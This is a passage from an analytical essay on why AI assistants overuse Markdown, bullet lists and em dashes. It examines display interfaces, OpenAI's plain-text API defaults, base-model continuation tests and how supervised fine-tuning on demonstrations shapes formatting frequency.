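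The real app needs to be tested as a separate condition. If the API with the published prompt gives lists in 30% of answers and the app gives them in 50%, the difference could come from unpublished instructions, saved preferences or a different model version. Comparisons among the API conditions would still be valid, because they all leave out the same things.

### How the screen can affect a model that never sees it

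A language model cannot see the rendered page, so the display can affect it only through the people who build and judge the model, or through text that describes the display. That influence may end up in the weights, in which case removing the system prompt will not reveal it.

A product can influence the model's formatting through demonstrations. If the product renders Markdown, its developers have a reason to request it in their guidelines for people who write example answers, and SFT then teaches the model to produce it. Those writers might never have put asterisks around a phrase if the product had displayed the asterisks instead of formatting the phrase.

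The interface raters use can also affect a model's formatting. If it renders Markdown, the rater sees a tidy list, but the reward model learns from the raw text, with its hyphens and asterisks. If it shows the raw text, the rater may dislike the clutter. The same rater, with the same tastes, could therefore favour formatting in one tool and oppose it in the other.

The formula for preference training given earlier shows how far apart the resulting models could be. Suppose a model formats 20% of its answers before preference training, which is odds of 1 to 4. If raters see rendered answers and their preference multiplies the odds by four, the odds become 1 to 1 and the model formats 50% of its answers. If raters see raw symbols and their preference divides the odds by four, the odds become 1 to 16 and the model formats about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a claim like "raters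 like bullets" is incomplete without describing what the raters saw.

Researchers could test this route by showing the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, with the Markdown rendered for one group and raw for the other, and training a reward model on each group's judgements. Model judges read the raw symbols and, as in *Judging the Judges*, may favour Markdown even more than people do, so a developer who uses one could reward Markdown even for a product that can't display it.

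The interface can influence formatting more directly through the system prompt, where developers can describe the display. The forum participant who wrote a prompt in nested bullets also told the model that its "response rendering environment" required Markdown. Such an instruction affects only the answers given under it. But if a developer later trains a new model on those answers without the prompt, the new model can learn to use the layout by default. OpenAI's goblins spread similarly, from answers written under the Nerdy prompt to answers written without it.

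Developers can also choose a formatting default for each place where they offer the model. A person reading in a chat window may want headings, while a program that puts the answer into an email or a database field may need plain text. OpenAI has done this openly, and its models are the best-documented example.

### OpenAI's Markdown switch

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, described such a choice as a setting called "interactive". With the setting on, which was the default, the model would use Markdown and a chatty style with clarifying questions. With it off, the model would use minimal formatting and return only what the developer had requested. OpenAI was still building support for the setting at the time, so the document is better evidence of the company's intentions than of how any model behaved.

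In December 2024, OpenAI made plain text the default in the API for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Its documentation, quoted in *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting*, stated that these models would avoid Markdown starting with o1-2024-12-17, a version of o1. Developers who wanted Markdown had to put the words "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the developer message, OpenAI's newer name for a system prompt that a developer writes.

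In *OpenAI reasoning models*, Willison describes finding the default by accident. Willison gave the reasoning model o3-mini the code of a small software project and asked for a detailed README, the introductory file that programmers normally write in Markdown. The model's lists used the typographic bullet "•" instead of Markdown's hyphens or asterisks, which Willison first took for a bug. When Willison added "Formatting re-enabled" to the start of the same prompt, the new answer used proper Markdown, with bold text inside the list items.

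These were single runs, but the difference is what we would expect from OpenAI's documentation. The plain default did not remove the list, and it changed how the model wrote its formatting at least as much as whether it used any. A program that counts Markdown bullets would have found a large effect, even though both responses contained a list. Testers therefore need to count typographic bullets, numbered lines and short title-like lines as well as Markdown symbols, or they will mistake a change in notation for a decrease in formatting.

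After Willison wrote about this, Nikunj Handa of OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was "weird". Handa called it a temporary measure for the existing o-series models and promised that developers would later be able to turn Markdown on or off with ordinary written instructions.

The next models in the series, o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025, and developers soon reported that the switch had stopped working. On release day, one developer started a forum thread saying that both models still returned plain text when the request began with "Formatting re-enabled". Another participant had more success with o3 by putting detailed Markdown instructions at the end of the system message. A later participant thought the switch had worked for a while and then stopped. OpenAI gave no official answer in the thread.

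The reports come from a handful of users, and it is unclear from the first whether the words were on the first line of the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation required them. If the switch did fail, that would fit Handa's description of it as temporary, and testers could not assume that a switch documented for one model will work on its successor, even one with a similar name.

The participant who wrote the detailed instructions also remarked that the model's output was full of long dashes. An em dash doesn't need rendering, so a developer who turns off Markdown for plain-text apps has no technical reason to turn off dashes too. Even if the interface explains a model's headings and bullets, it may not explain its em dashes.

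With GPT-5, OpenAI kept a plain default in the API but replaced the special phrase with ordinary instructions, as Handa had promised. The company describes prompts that ask for Markdown as "largely successful", so they may sometimes fail. Its sample prompt restores formatting but also limits it, asking for Markdown only where it is "semantically correct", such as for code, lists and tables. A tester who uses this prompt to measure how much GPT-5 formats when allowed to will also be measuring the effect of that limit, so it's worth adding a condition that says only that the app renders Markdown.

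OpenAI advises repeating the instruction every three to five user messages, which suggests that the effect of a system prompt may fade during a conversation. If it does, a test on opening questions may not match what users see later. GPT-5 might start with the requested Markdown and drift back to plain text, while a model with a strong habit of using bullets might start in prose and drift back to bullets. A tester can measure this by asking the same question in the first message and in the tenth, after a fixed set of earlier exchanges. Those exchanges need a neutral layout, because the model may copy the formatting of its own previous answers.

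OpenAI does recommend bullets in some cases. The same guide includes a prompt for a coding agent that tells GPT-5 to describe small changes in brief bullet points. It also advises developers who use GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to have it summarise its thinking at the start of the answer, for example in a bullet list, because this improves results on harder tasks. In both cases the bullets come from the developer's instructions, and the second instruction is unrelated to raters' taste or the answer's appearance.

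### A trained default or a hidden instruction

OpenAI says GPT-5 defaults to plain text to stay compatible with apps that may not render Markdown, which is direct evidence that a display can determine a formatting default. The o1 documentation quoted in the forum thread gives the rule without the reason, so the same motive is likely but less certain.

The evidence also concerns the removal of formatting, so it doesn't establish that ChatGPT uses headings because its window renders them. The "interactive" setting makes that explanation plausible, but a developer can turn off a habit for one display even if the other display didn't cause it. The habit might have come from web text or from raters, with OpenAI only choosing where to allow it.

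OpenAI could have produced the plain default in two ways. It could have trained the model to write plain text whenever an API request doesn't ask for Markdown, or added an instruction, hidden from developers, telling the model to avoid Markdown unless the developer message contained certain words. Either method would produce plain answers by default and Markdown when the developer asks for it. Handa's comment that OpenAI "had to" do this for the existing models is consistent with both, and so is the reported failure on o3 and o4-mini.

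A tester can look for hidden text, but the checks are weak. When asked to repeat its instructions, the model may refuse or invent an answer. Comparing the number of input tokens billed with the number sent could reveal an extra message, but only if the provider bills for it. If GPT-5 followed a developer's request for Markdown less reliably than comparable requests, such as ones about length, that might suggest a competing instruction, but a strongly trained habit would produce the same result.

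Either a hidden instruction or training could suppress Markdown in a model's API output, and anyone looking for the cause needs to know which. If a hidden instruction suppresses it, the weights may still contain a strong formatting habit. If training suppressed it, the habit in the weights is itself conditional, and the model may format freely when it has signs that a person is reading in a chat window. Someone who only wants to change the formatting may not need to know the cause, since a clear instruction often works in both cases.

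An empty system prompt is therefore not a neutral condition, since OpenAI may want plain text from GPT-5 in exactly that case. GPT-5.4 wrote essays without any Markdown when Freeburg sent no system prompt. It may have had no inclination to format essays, or it may have inherited GPT-5's API default. To tell which, a tester can add one sentence to an otherwise empty prompt, stating either that the app renders Markdown or that it shows plain text. If formatting changes with that sentence, the model has a habit that depends on the display. If the model uses no formatting in either case, the default is less likely to be masking a strong formatting habit, at least for that kind of question.

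The app and the API may also run different models. The system prompt for Opus 5 describes one such case, in which a user selects Fable but Anthropic's safeguards send the question to Opus 5. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, mostly with questions on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. That is too few sessions to explain a large overall difference in formatting, but the switch could distort results from a test set made up of such questions. With other products, outsiders may not know whether the chat and API versions use the same weights.

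Models with downloadable weights avoid most of these problems because the tester can run them locally and control every input token, including the template that marks where each message begins. Some templates insert a default system message when the tester supplies none, so the tester should print the final input before running the test. If the model still writes headings and bullets when that input contains no request for them, the habit is in its weights, and the next step is to find out which stage of training produced it.

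## What the base model does before assistant training

Pretraining is the earliest stage that could cause a model to format its answers without being told to. To check, a tester can ask the base model the same questions and count the headings, lists and em dashes in its answers. But a base model only continues text, so the tester has to write a prompt that an answer would naturally follow, and that prompt can itself cause the formatting.

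### Getting answers from a model that only continues text

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes how a base model given only a question may repeat it, make up more questions, add background or answer it clumsily. The three main ways to get a more useful response are to give the model a passage to continue, a question-and-answer template or a few worked examples.

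The first method works well for essays and articles. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared each continuation with the rest of the original. The base models continued the text. The chat models often treated the passage as a task and summarised it or answered questions in it, so the researchers added a system prompt telling them to continue in the same style. The base and chat models therefore did not receive identical input.

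*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the collections of text from this research, reports that the base models generally stayed closer to the human style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a similar experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, in which Llama base models imitated human writing better than their chat versions did. Both experiments measured grammar and vocabulary, not bullets. But if base models follow the style of the preceding text this closely, they probably have no single rate of formatting, and would produce many headings after the opening of a software manual and almost none after the opening of a novel.

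A tester can get a base model to answer questions by using a template that marks where the question ends and the answer begins. Lin and colleagues chose a Markdown-style template because it worked best. That was reasonable for their purpose, but Markdown in the prompt can lead the model to continue in Markdown. Plain labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" are safer, though they may still suggest an exam paper or a help page, which have layouts of their own.

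Worked examples have an even stronger effect. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts three questions with model answers before the real question. They wrote the answers to resemble ChatGPT's, with a summary at the end and, where appropriate, numbered points that each had a topic, a colon and some details. With this prompt, the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 out of 5 from OpenAI models acting as judges, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat version. The same prompt would be almost useless for measuring the base model's own formatting habit, because the model could simply be copying the lists in the examples. The examples also affected length, with Llama 2 7B averaging 87 words per answer after plain examples and 200 after the restyled ones.

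Plain examples bias the result in the opposite direction, since seeing three prose answers makes the model more likely to write the fourth in prose. Qiu and colleagues used one formatted set and one plain set, as described earlier, which at least gives a range. Suppose a base model uses lists in 80% of answers after formatted examples and 5% after plain ones. The tester then knows that the model can write lists and follows the layout it sees, but knows very little about its default. If the model still uses lists in 50% of answers after plain examples, that is good evidence of an existing tendency.

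If a model's weights are downloadable, a tester can also read its probabilities directly. For instance, after "Some common kinds of renewable energy are", the tester can compare the probability of a line break and a list marker with the probability of continuing the sentence. This method can measure even a list that the model would start only once in a thousand attempts, and the tester can repeat it at every later checkpoint.

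### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

A base model's training data may already include many chatbot answers. Milička and colleagues compare the OpenAI base model davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", the metal produced before atomic tests contaminated the supply, but they call the model only "relatively" clean. They say that training on other models' outputs cannot be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral.

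*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family that includes Llama 3.1, shows how this could happen. The pretraining data runs to the end of 2023, which gave people 13 months after ChatGPT's release to post its answers online. Meta also experimented with a quality filter made by having Llama 2's chat model label whether web documents met set quality requirements, then training a smaller model on those labels. If the chat model favored pages with headings and lists, the filter would have selected more of them, and the new base model would have learned an assistant's formatting preferences from pages that people wrote. Meta doesn't report whether the chat model favored such pages.

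Developers may also change the data mix towards the end of pretraining. Meta added small amounts of high-quality code and maths, and OLMo 2's developers introduced a specialised mix at this point. Such a mix can include questions with worked answers, which look much like SFT demonstrations even though the developer still calls the result a base model.

If a recent base model often formats its output, the source could be ordinary web pages, chatbot answers or instruction data. To narrow this down, a tester can search the training text, if the developer has published it, or try a base model from before late 2022. The older model will also differ in size and quality, so a difference in formatting would be weak evidence at best.

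### The 2023 token-shift analysis

Lin and colleagues also measured what assistant training changes, one token at a time. They had an assistant answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

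For Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of positions were unshifted. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 5% to 7% of positions were shifted. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals, while facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues concluded that assistant training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

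Some of the shifted tokens start lists: "Here" in "Here are some", "including" before a colon, and "1" before a full stop. This suggests that the base models could already continue a list, and that training mostly changed how often they started one. A single shifted token can therefore determine the layout of a whole answer, so training may have had a large effect on formatting even though it shifted a low percentage of tokens.

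Lin and colleagues presumed that ChatGPT's lists came from human feedback, but they didn't test this. Two of their three assistants, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had been through SFT only, and their frequently shifted tokens resembled those of Llama 2's chat model. Demonstrations can evidently produce this kind of shift without rater reward.

The method has two weaknesses for anyone studying formatting. It ignores changes in probability that don't change the ranking. If training raised the probability of starting a list from 30% to 90%, and the list marker was already the top choice at 30%, the position would count as unshifted although lists had become three times as common. The base model also receives the assistant's answer so far, including any list already started, so the test doesn't show what it would have written on its own.

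In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found that a base model and its assistant-trained version tend to disagree on the next token where the base model is uncertain. On maths problems, Llama 2 70B and its chat version disagreed more than 90% of the time when the base model gave its top token a probability below 10%. Positions where that probability was below 50% made up 11% of the total but contained over 80% of the disagreements. This fits the idea that training often settles choices the base model had left open, although Fei and colleagues did not count lists.

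One existing technique has a small assistant model supply a word at uncertain points and then lets a large base model carry on. To test where formatting comes from, a tester could instead supply only the first few words of an assistant's answer and see whether the base model goes on to write a list. If it does, most of the layout was already available from pretraining, and assistant training only had to change the opening.

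*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured how well base and assistant-trained models predicted the words of existing documents, then used an automated method to find the kinds of text where one did better. Llama 2 7B's chat version predicted text worse than the base model overall, but did better on markup and web-related content. Assistant training may therefore have made some formatting more probable even in documents that weren't chat answers. Tjuatja and Neubig did not report the same advantage for OLMo 2, and they used another language model to help label the categories.

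These results are for particular models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The percentages may not hold for a recent assistant, especially one that has been through a long RLVR stage.

### Are em dashes left over from Markdown?

Freeburg offers the most developed theory tracing a formatting habit to pretraining text. Markdown uses hyphens, though not em dashes, to mark structure. A hyphen starts a list item, and a row of hyphens makes a dividing line. Freeburg argues that models trained on a lot of Markdown learn to use dashes as boundaries between ideas. When someone asks for prose, the headings and bullets disappear, but the em dash remains because it is also ordinary punctuation.

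To test this, Freeburg asked twelve chat models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote on only three because of rate limits. In a second condition, the prompt also asked for flowing prose paragraphs and banned Markdown, headings, bullets, bold text and lists. It didn't mention em dashes. The figures are per 1,000 words:

| Model | Em dashes, essay prompt only | Em dashes, Markdown banned | Markdown features, essay prompt only |
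|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
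| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ban on Markdown removed it from every model's output except Claude Haiku 3.5's, which still had 0.9 Markdown features per 1,000 words. The em dashes mostly survived in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, as Freeburg expected. But this result doesn't favour Freeburg's theory over others, because the ban would also have left GPT-4.1's em dashes in place if the model had learned them from novels or if raters had liked them.

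When a prompt asked for "flowing prose" and banned Markdown, Claude Opus 4.6's use of em dashes fell by 98%, although the prompt never mentioned them. Em dashes and Markdown could be linked in this model, or Claude could associate "flowing prose" with fewer interruptions. A tester could find out by putting the request and the ban in separate prompts.

If one underlying tendency produced both Markdown and em dashes, models that use more of one should also use more of the other. Across the twelve models in the table, the correlation is about 0.57. This supports the theory only weakly, because models from the same company are likely to resemble each other for many reasons, and there are clear exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 used very little Markdown but many em dashes, and GPT-4o Mini used nearly as much Markdown as GPT-4.1 but fewer than half as many em dashes.

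In a follow-up with four models, Freeburg added an explicit instruction not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them completely, but GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57. Freeburg takes the remaining em dashes as a sign of a deep structural tendency, but any strong habit could survive an instruction. The follow-up also repeated the two original conditions. The ban on Markdown reduced GPT-4.1's em dashes by 14% the first time and 29% the second, and DeepSeek V3's by 22% and then 45%. Because the results varied this much between runs, small differences between models in the table mean little.

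The finding that Llama models produce no em dashes seems solid. Freeburg found none in about 40,000 words from the two Llama models. AI Productivity describes a separate test by Mike Chambers in which eight Llama models produced none in 40 responses to conversational prompts.

Freeburg attributes the differences between companies to RLHF, but uses the term for everything after pretraining and acknowledges that demonstrations, system-prompt defaults and other factors contribute. Meta used several rounds of SFT and DPO for Llama 3, and either could have removed the em dashes. The differences between companies therefore don't show that raters were responsible.

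### The base-model evidence for Freeburg's theory

The twelve-model test involved only finished assistants, so Freeburg's evidence about pretraining comes from comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Per 1,000 words, the base version produced 0.49 em dashes and about 3.4 Markdown features, while the chat version produced no em dashes and 0.5 Markdown features. Freeburg concludes that pretraining had created a tendency that Meta's later training suppressed.

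The base model's rate is based on only four em dashes, so its 95% interval is wide (0.13 to 1.25) and overlaps with the chat model's (0 to 0.40). If both versions had the same underlying rate, there would be about a 5% chance of all four em dashes appearing in the base model's essays. The chat model also produced no em dashes in the main test, which makes a real difference more likely. But em dashes often come in pairs around an aside, so these four may be only two independent events.

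Even if the difference is real, the base model's em dash rate of 0.49 is low compared with the mean of 3.23 for Freeburg's human essays. A model that learned from ordinary prose would be expected to use a few em dashes, so Markdown isn't needed to explain them.

The Markdown counts are larger, but not much more reliable. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 1.91 Markdown features per 1,000 words in the main test and about 0.5 in this one. Compared with the higher figure, the base model's rate is less than twice the chat model's instead of six times as high. One or two essays full of bullets could account for many of the 28 features.

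Freeburg doesn't explain how the base model was prompted, which could matter more than the sample size. If it received the same instruction as the chat models, it may have continued with a worksheet or a list of further assignments. The headings and numbers would then reflect the kind of document the instruction suggested. Giving the base model the openings of real essays to continue would avoid this problem.

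Freeburg also assumes that all twelve models learned from text full of Markdown. Meta's report contradicts this for much of Llama 3's data. Meta found that Markdown harmed a model trained mainly on web text, and wrote that "we remove all markdown markers" from the web data. *MDEval* cites this as an example of a common practice and concludes that models develop much of their Markdown skill during fine-tuning. Some Markdown may have remained in Llama 3's code data, which made up 17% of the mix and was processed separately, but Llama 3.1 is still a poor example of Markdown-heavy pretraining.

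Because the theory that Markdown in training data leads to em dashes is so hard to falsify, Freeburg suggests a stronger test: a model trained on very little Markdown should produce few em dashes even before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1's low rate fits that prediction, but supporting the theory also requires a base model that saw a lot of Markdown and uses many em dashes, and Freeburg has none. Freeburg writes that base weights from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not public, but DeepSeek has released the base version of V3, whose chat version produced 6.95 em dashes per 1,000 words. Comparing the two versions would be far more informative than the Llama comparison.

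### Are em dashes left over from old books?

In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke proposes a different source in the pretraining text, older printed books. Goedecke reports that GPT-3.5 did not overuse em dashes, GPT-4o used about ten times as many, and GPT-4.1 used even more. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, AI companies wanted more high-quality text and began scanning printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. Many of these books may have been from the late 1800s and early 1900s, when writers used more dashes. In a study Goedecke quotes, dash use peaked at about 0.35% of words in 1860, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades.

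The timing makes this plausible, but the em dash rates in older books are too low to explain GPT-4.1's rate on their own. A rate of 0.35% is 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, so a model that wrote exactly like an average book from 1860 would use only about a third of GPT-4.1's 10.62. Goedecke mentions that *Moby-Dick* has 1,728 em dashes, which in a novel of roughly 210,000 words is about 8 per 1,000, still below GPT-4.1. And a rise of about 30% in part of the training text can't by itself produce a tenfold rise in the output. Some later stage would have to amplify it, and that stage could equally have amplified the em dashes in modern prose.

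Goedecke raises other objections. OpenAI may have scanned its books before GPT-3.5, and the pirated books that companies used earlier may have included many old ones. It is also odd that a model would learn punctuation but little else from nineteenth-century books, since chatbots don't otherwise write like Melville. Newer models could have picked up the habit from older models' output.

Freeburg thinks the two theories are compatible, but argues that only the Markdown theory explains why em dashes survive a ban on formatting. But the book theory explains this at least as easily, because a ban on Markdown doesn't cover the punctuation used in novels.

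Goedecke also tested one version of the rater-reward explanation, in which raters in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya favoured em dashes because their local English uses more of them. In a collection of Nigerian English, the number of em dashes was 0.022% of the word count, roughly a tenth of the general rate. This counts against the dialect version, but raters could have liked em dashes for other reasons, such as their seeming conversational.

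According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcast host Theo Von that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that he now thought there were too many. Altman didn't explain how the team did this, and his remark covers only OpenAI's models. But it offers a simpler explanation than training on old books for at least part of the increase in em dashes after GPT-3.5. In June 2026, Czuma still left open whether models learned to use em dashes from edited prose, rewards or both.

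A continuation test could help separate these explanations. If pretraining on old books caused the excess, a base model that continues a modern essay should use more em dashes than the human author used in the rest of the essay. If the base model matches the author and the chat version exceeds both, the excess came from later training. Milička and colleagues have already generated suitable texts with the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, but a Llama model may have no excess to explain, so the test would be more useful with DeepSeek V3.

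## Demonstrations written to annotation guidelines

If a base model mostly writes prose and its SFT checkpoint answers in bullets, the habit probably came from the demonstrations. Nobody scores the model's answers during SFT, so it can learn a formatting habit even if nobody compared formatted answers with plain ones. The people who wrote the demonstrations may have used lists because they preferred them or because their annotation guidelines called for them.

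### How SFT installs a habit without a reward

Suppose that 60% of the demonstrations for advice questions contain a list. For simplicity, suppose also that a single token starts either a list or a sentence, and that the base model gives the list a probability of 20%.

Each demonstration with a list pushes that probability up, and each prose demonstration pushes it down. The push is larger when the model gave the demonstration's layout a low probability. If p is the model's current probability of a list and q is the share of demonstrations that contain one, the average push on the list token's score is proportional to

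q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

At the start of training the push is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so lists become more likely. The push shrinks as p rises and reaches zero when p is 60%. If p went above 60%, the push would turn negative and lower p again.

The loss at this token has its minimum in the same place:

average loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

| Model's probability of a list | Average loss when 60% of demonstrations have a list |
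|---|---|
| 20% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 1.85 |

A model that almost always used a list would predict the demonstrations worse than the base model does, because it would assign very low probability to the 40% written in prose. SFT therefore does not push a model to exaggerate a habit. A reward for lists keeps favoring more of them, limited only by any penalty the developer adds for drifting from the starting model.

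In a real answer the choice is spread over many tokens, but the same principle applies. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as moving a model towards a target distribution of behaviours, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) lists answer formatting among the things SFT can teach in reasoning tasks. A well-fitted model also matches the writers' rate for each kind of question. If the demonstrations contain fewer lists than the base model would write, SFT makes the model write fewer lists, which may partly explain the drop in Markdown that Freeburg found in Llama 3.1 8B.

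In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. When asked how a bright six-year-old could make friends, the model answered with a short introduction, a bulleted list of suggestions and a closing paragraph. Its shakshuka recipe put the ingredients and instructions under separate headings. But it used prose for a comedy routine, a reply to a pizza order and advice about a crush on a colleague. The researchers picked these samples, so they don't show how often the model used lists. They do show that a model can use unrequested lists selectively without reinforcement learning from raters.

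Like Lin and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues think that such training mostly selects among formats the model already knows from pretraining.

### When the model doesn't match the demonstrations

The match can fail on requests that the demonstrations barely cover, because the model then has to generalise from other kinds of request. Even a few examples can have a large effect. Zhou and colleagues report that six examples could determine whether their model was able to write text with a complex structure. Those six made up 0.6% of the dataset, but the model would not be limited to using such structures in 0.6% of the answers that call for them.

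The mix of tasks in a large dataset makes it plausible that formatting spreads from one task to another. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the demonstrations behind Tülu 3. About 36% were maths and 15% were coding, while editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 10%. If the maths solutions use numbered steps, the model might start numbering its advice as well. A tester can check for this by comparing how often the model uses lists when answering advice questions with how often the advice demonstrations use them. A much higher rate in the model suggests that the layout came from elsewhere in the data, or that the base model already had the habit.

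Sampling temperature can also distort the match. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of one token against another to the power 1/T. If a model has a 60% chance of starting a list at temperature 1, it has a 64% chance at 0.7, the temperature Zhou and colleagues used, and an 88% chance at 0.2.

As described earlier, when there are only two possible openings, a model sampled at temperature zero always uses the majority format. With more openings, it can always use the minority format instead. Suppose 25% of answers are lists beginning with "Here", 20% are lists beginning with "Sure", 15% are lists beginning with "1", and the other 40% are prose beginning with "You". Lists make up 60% of answers, but "You" is the most probable first token, so at temperature zero the model would always write prose. A tester who wants to compare a model with its demonstrations should sample at a temperature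 of 1 without top-p.

Developers often deliberately keep training a model on demonstrations after it begins to overfit them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, report that the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes anyway because this improved the scores from raters and from the reward model. Zhou and colleagues also found that answers improved while the model got worse at predicting held-out text. They chose their final version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes.

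An overfitted model tends to be overconfident. If a new question resembles one that a writer answered with a list, the model may use a list nearly every time, even if half of all writers would have chosen prose. On other questions it may use prose just as consistently. These errors could cancel out and leave the overall rate close to 60%, so the tester also needs to sample many answers to individual questions. Ideally, several people would answer the same questions, to show how much human writers vary in layout.

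The calculation also assumes that the opening of every demonstration has equal weight. If the training code first averages the loss within each answer, each token in a long answer counts for less. Suppose list answers are 400 tokens long and prose answers are 100. The opening of a list answer would then have a quarter of the weight of a prose answer's opening, and the best-fitting model would use lists only 27% of the time, although 60% of the demonstrations have them.

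Even when a model uses lists in the same share of answers as the demonstrations do, its lists can be too long. After each item, the model either adds another or stops. If it continues 80% of the time, the average list has five items, and at 85% it has nearly seven. A small upward error in this probability would raise the density of list items without changing how many answers contain a list.

### What published guidelines ask for

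OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's published system prompts describe how those companies want their models to behave, but they don't show what annotation guidelines the demonstration writers received.

The clearest formatting instructions for writers come from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected conversations written by people. LAION's *Guidelines* for the project ask writers to break up longer replies with paragraphs and line breaks, and to use Markdown "to better format lists, tables or blocks of code". A writer could take this as encouragement to use more lists, or only as advice on how to type a list that the answer needs anyway. The *Guidelines* don't mention headings, bold text or emojis, and they ask for concise replies in a consistent style, so a writer who followed every rule would not necessarily produce the heavily formatted answers that people complain about.

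These guidelines may have influenced more than one model. According to Djuhera and colleagues, the developers of Tülu 3 filtered existing collections, including OpenAssistant, when building their dataset. Any OpenAssistant replies that remained after filtering would have kept their layout.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task and revised them during the project. They published excerpts from the instructions for their final evaluation, in which labellers judged finished answers. In these excerpts, they ask for clear language and warn against long, rambling or repetitive answers, but don't mention lists, headings or Markdown. The people who wrote the demonstrations had a different task, so they may have received different advice about layout.

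Two other public documents for raters have no formatting rule either. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, partly adapted InstructGPT's guidelines and asked raters to choose the answer they personally found more useful. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from a company that supplies training data, has raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. If raters working under such instructions favour bullets, the guidelines are not the source of that preference.

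Guidelines can affect formatting without mentioning it. Mercor asks prompt writers to avoid yes-or-no questions and to encourage detailed responses. Detailed answers are longer, so a model trained on answers to these prompts could use more lists than one trained on answers to ordinary questions. Searching guidelines only for the word "Markdown" would miss this effect.

Guidelines from the largest developers would be more useful, but Djuhera and colleagues point out that most of the post-training datasets behind leading models remain private and that little information is available about how developers built them. Attributing a commercial assistant's formatting habits to its annotation guidelines is usually a plausible guess, because outsiders have not seen those guidelines.

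### What the demonstrations contain

When guidelines are unavailable or vague, the demonstrations are better evidence because they show what the writers did. InstructGPT's demonstrations were mostly very short. For prompts written by contractors, the average demonstration had 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer (about 14 words). For prompts from customers, the average was 88 tokens. Answers this short leave little room for headings and bullets, so they are an unlikely source for the long, structured style of later assistants. ChatGPT had its own training data, though, which these figures don't cover.

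The LIMA data were much better suited to teaching structure. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their 1,000 demonstrations from Stack Exchange and 200 from wikiHow. When they cleaned the Stack Exchange answers, they removed links, images and other HTML but kept code blocks and lists. This routine cleaning probably removed bold text too. If the model learned its layout from these answers, it should use lists far more readily than bold.

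The wikiHow articles made up only a fifth of the demonstrations, but they averaged 1,811 tokens each, which works out to about 53% of the dataset's answer text. The model therefore got a lot of practice at continuing how-to articles.

Zhou and colleagues wrote another 200 answers themselves in a uniform style, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Their early experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model, which is a reason for regular formatting whether or not raters like the format. This may also help explain why assistants sound more alike than people do. *SCAR* (2024), which proposes selecting demonstrations partly for consistent style, notes that GPT-3.5's answers often followed the same structure with bullet points, while answers from different people varied more. Filtering a mixed dataset for consistency could therefore increase the share of bullets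 even if the person filtering it had no preference for them.

*MDEval* reports that weaker open models scored about as well as GPT-4o on Markdown after SFT on a stronger model's answers. This shows that SFT can teach models to use Markdown well, but not that it determines how often they use it, because the score doesn't measure frequency.

To test frequency matching directly, researchers could count the lists in an open dataset, train a base model on it and count the lists in the model's answers. No Robots is a good candidate. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 demonstrations written by people, 9,500 for training and 500 for testing. The card's annotation process field is blank and it has no count of formatting, but the dataset is free to download, so anyone can run a Markdown parser over it.

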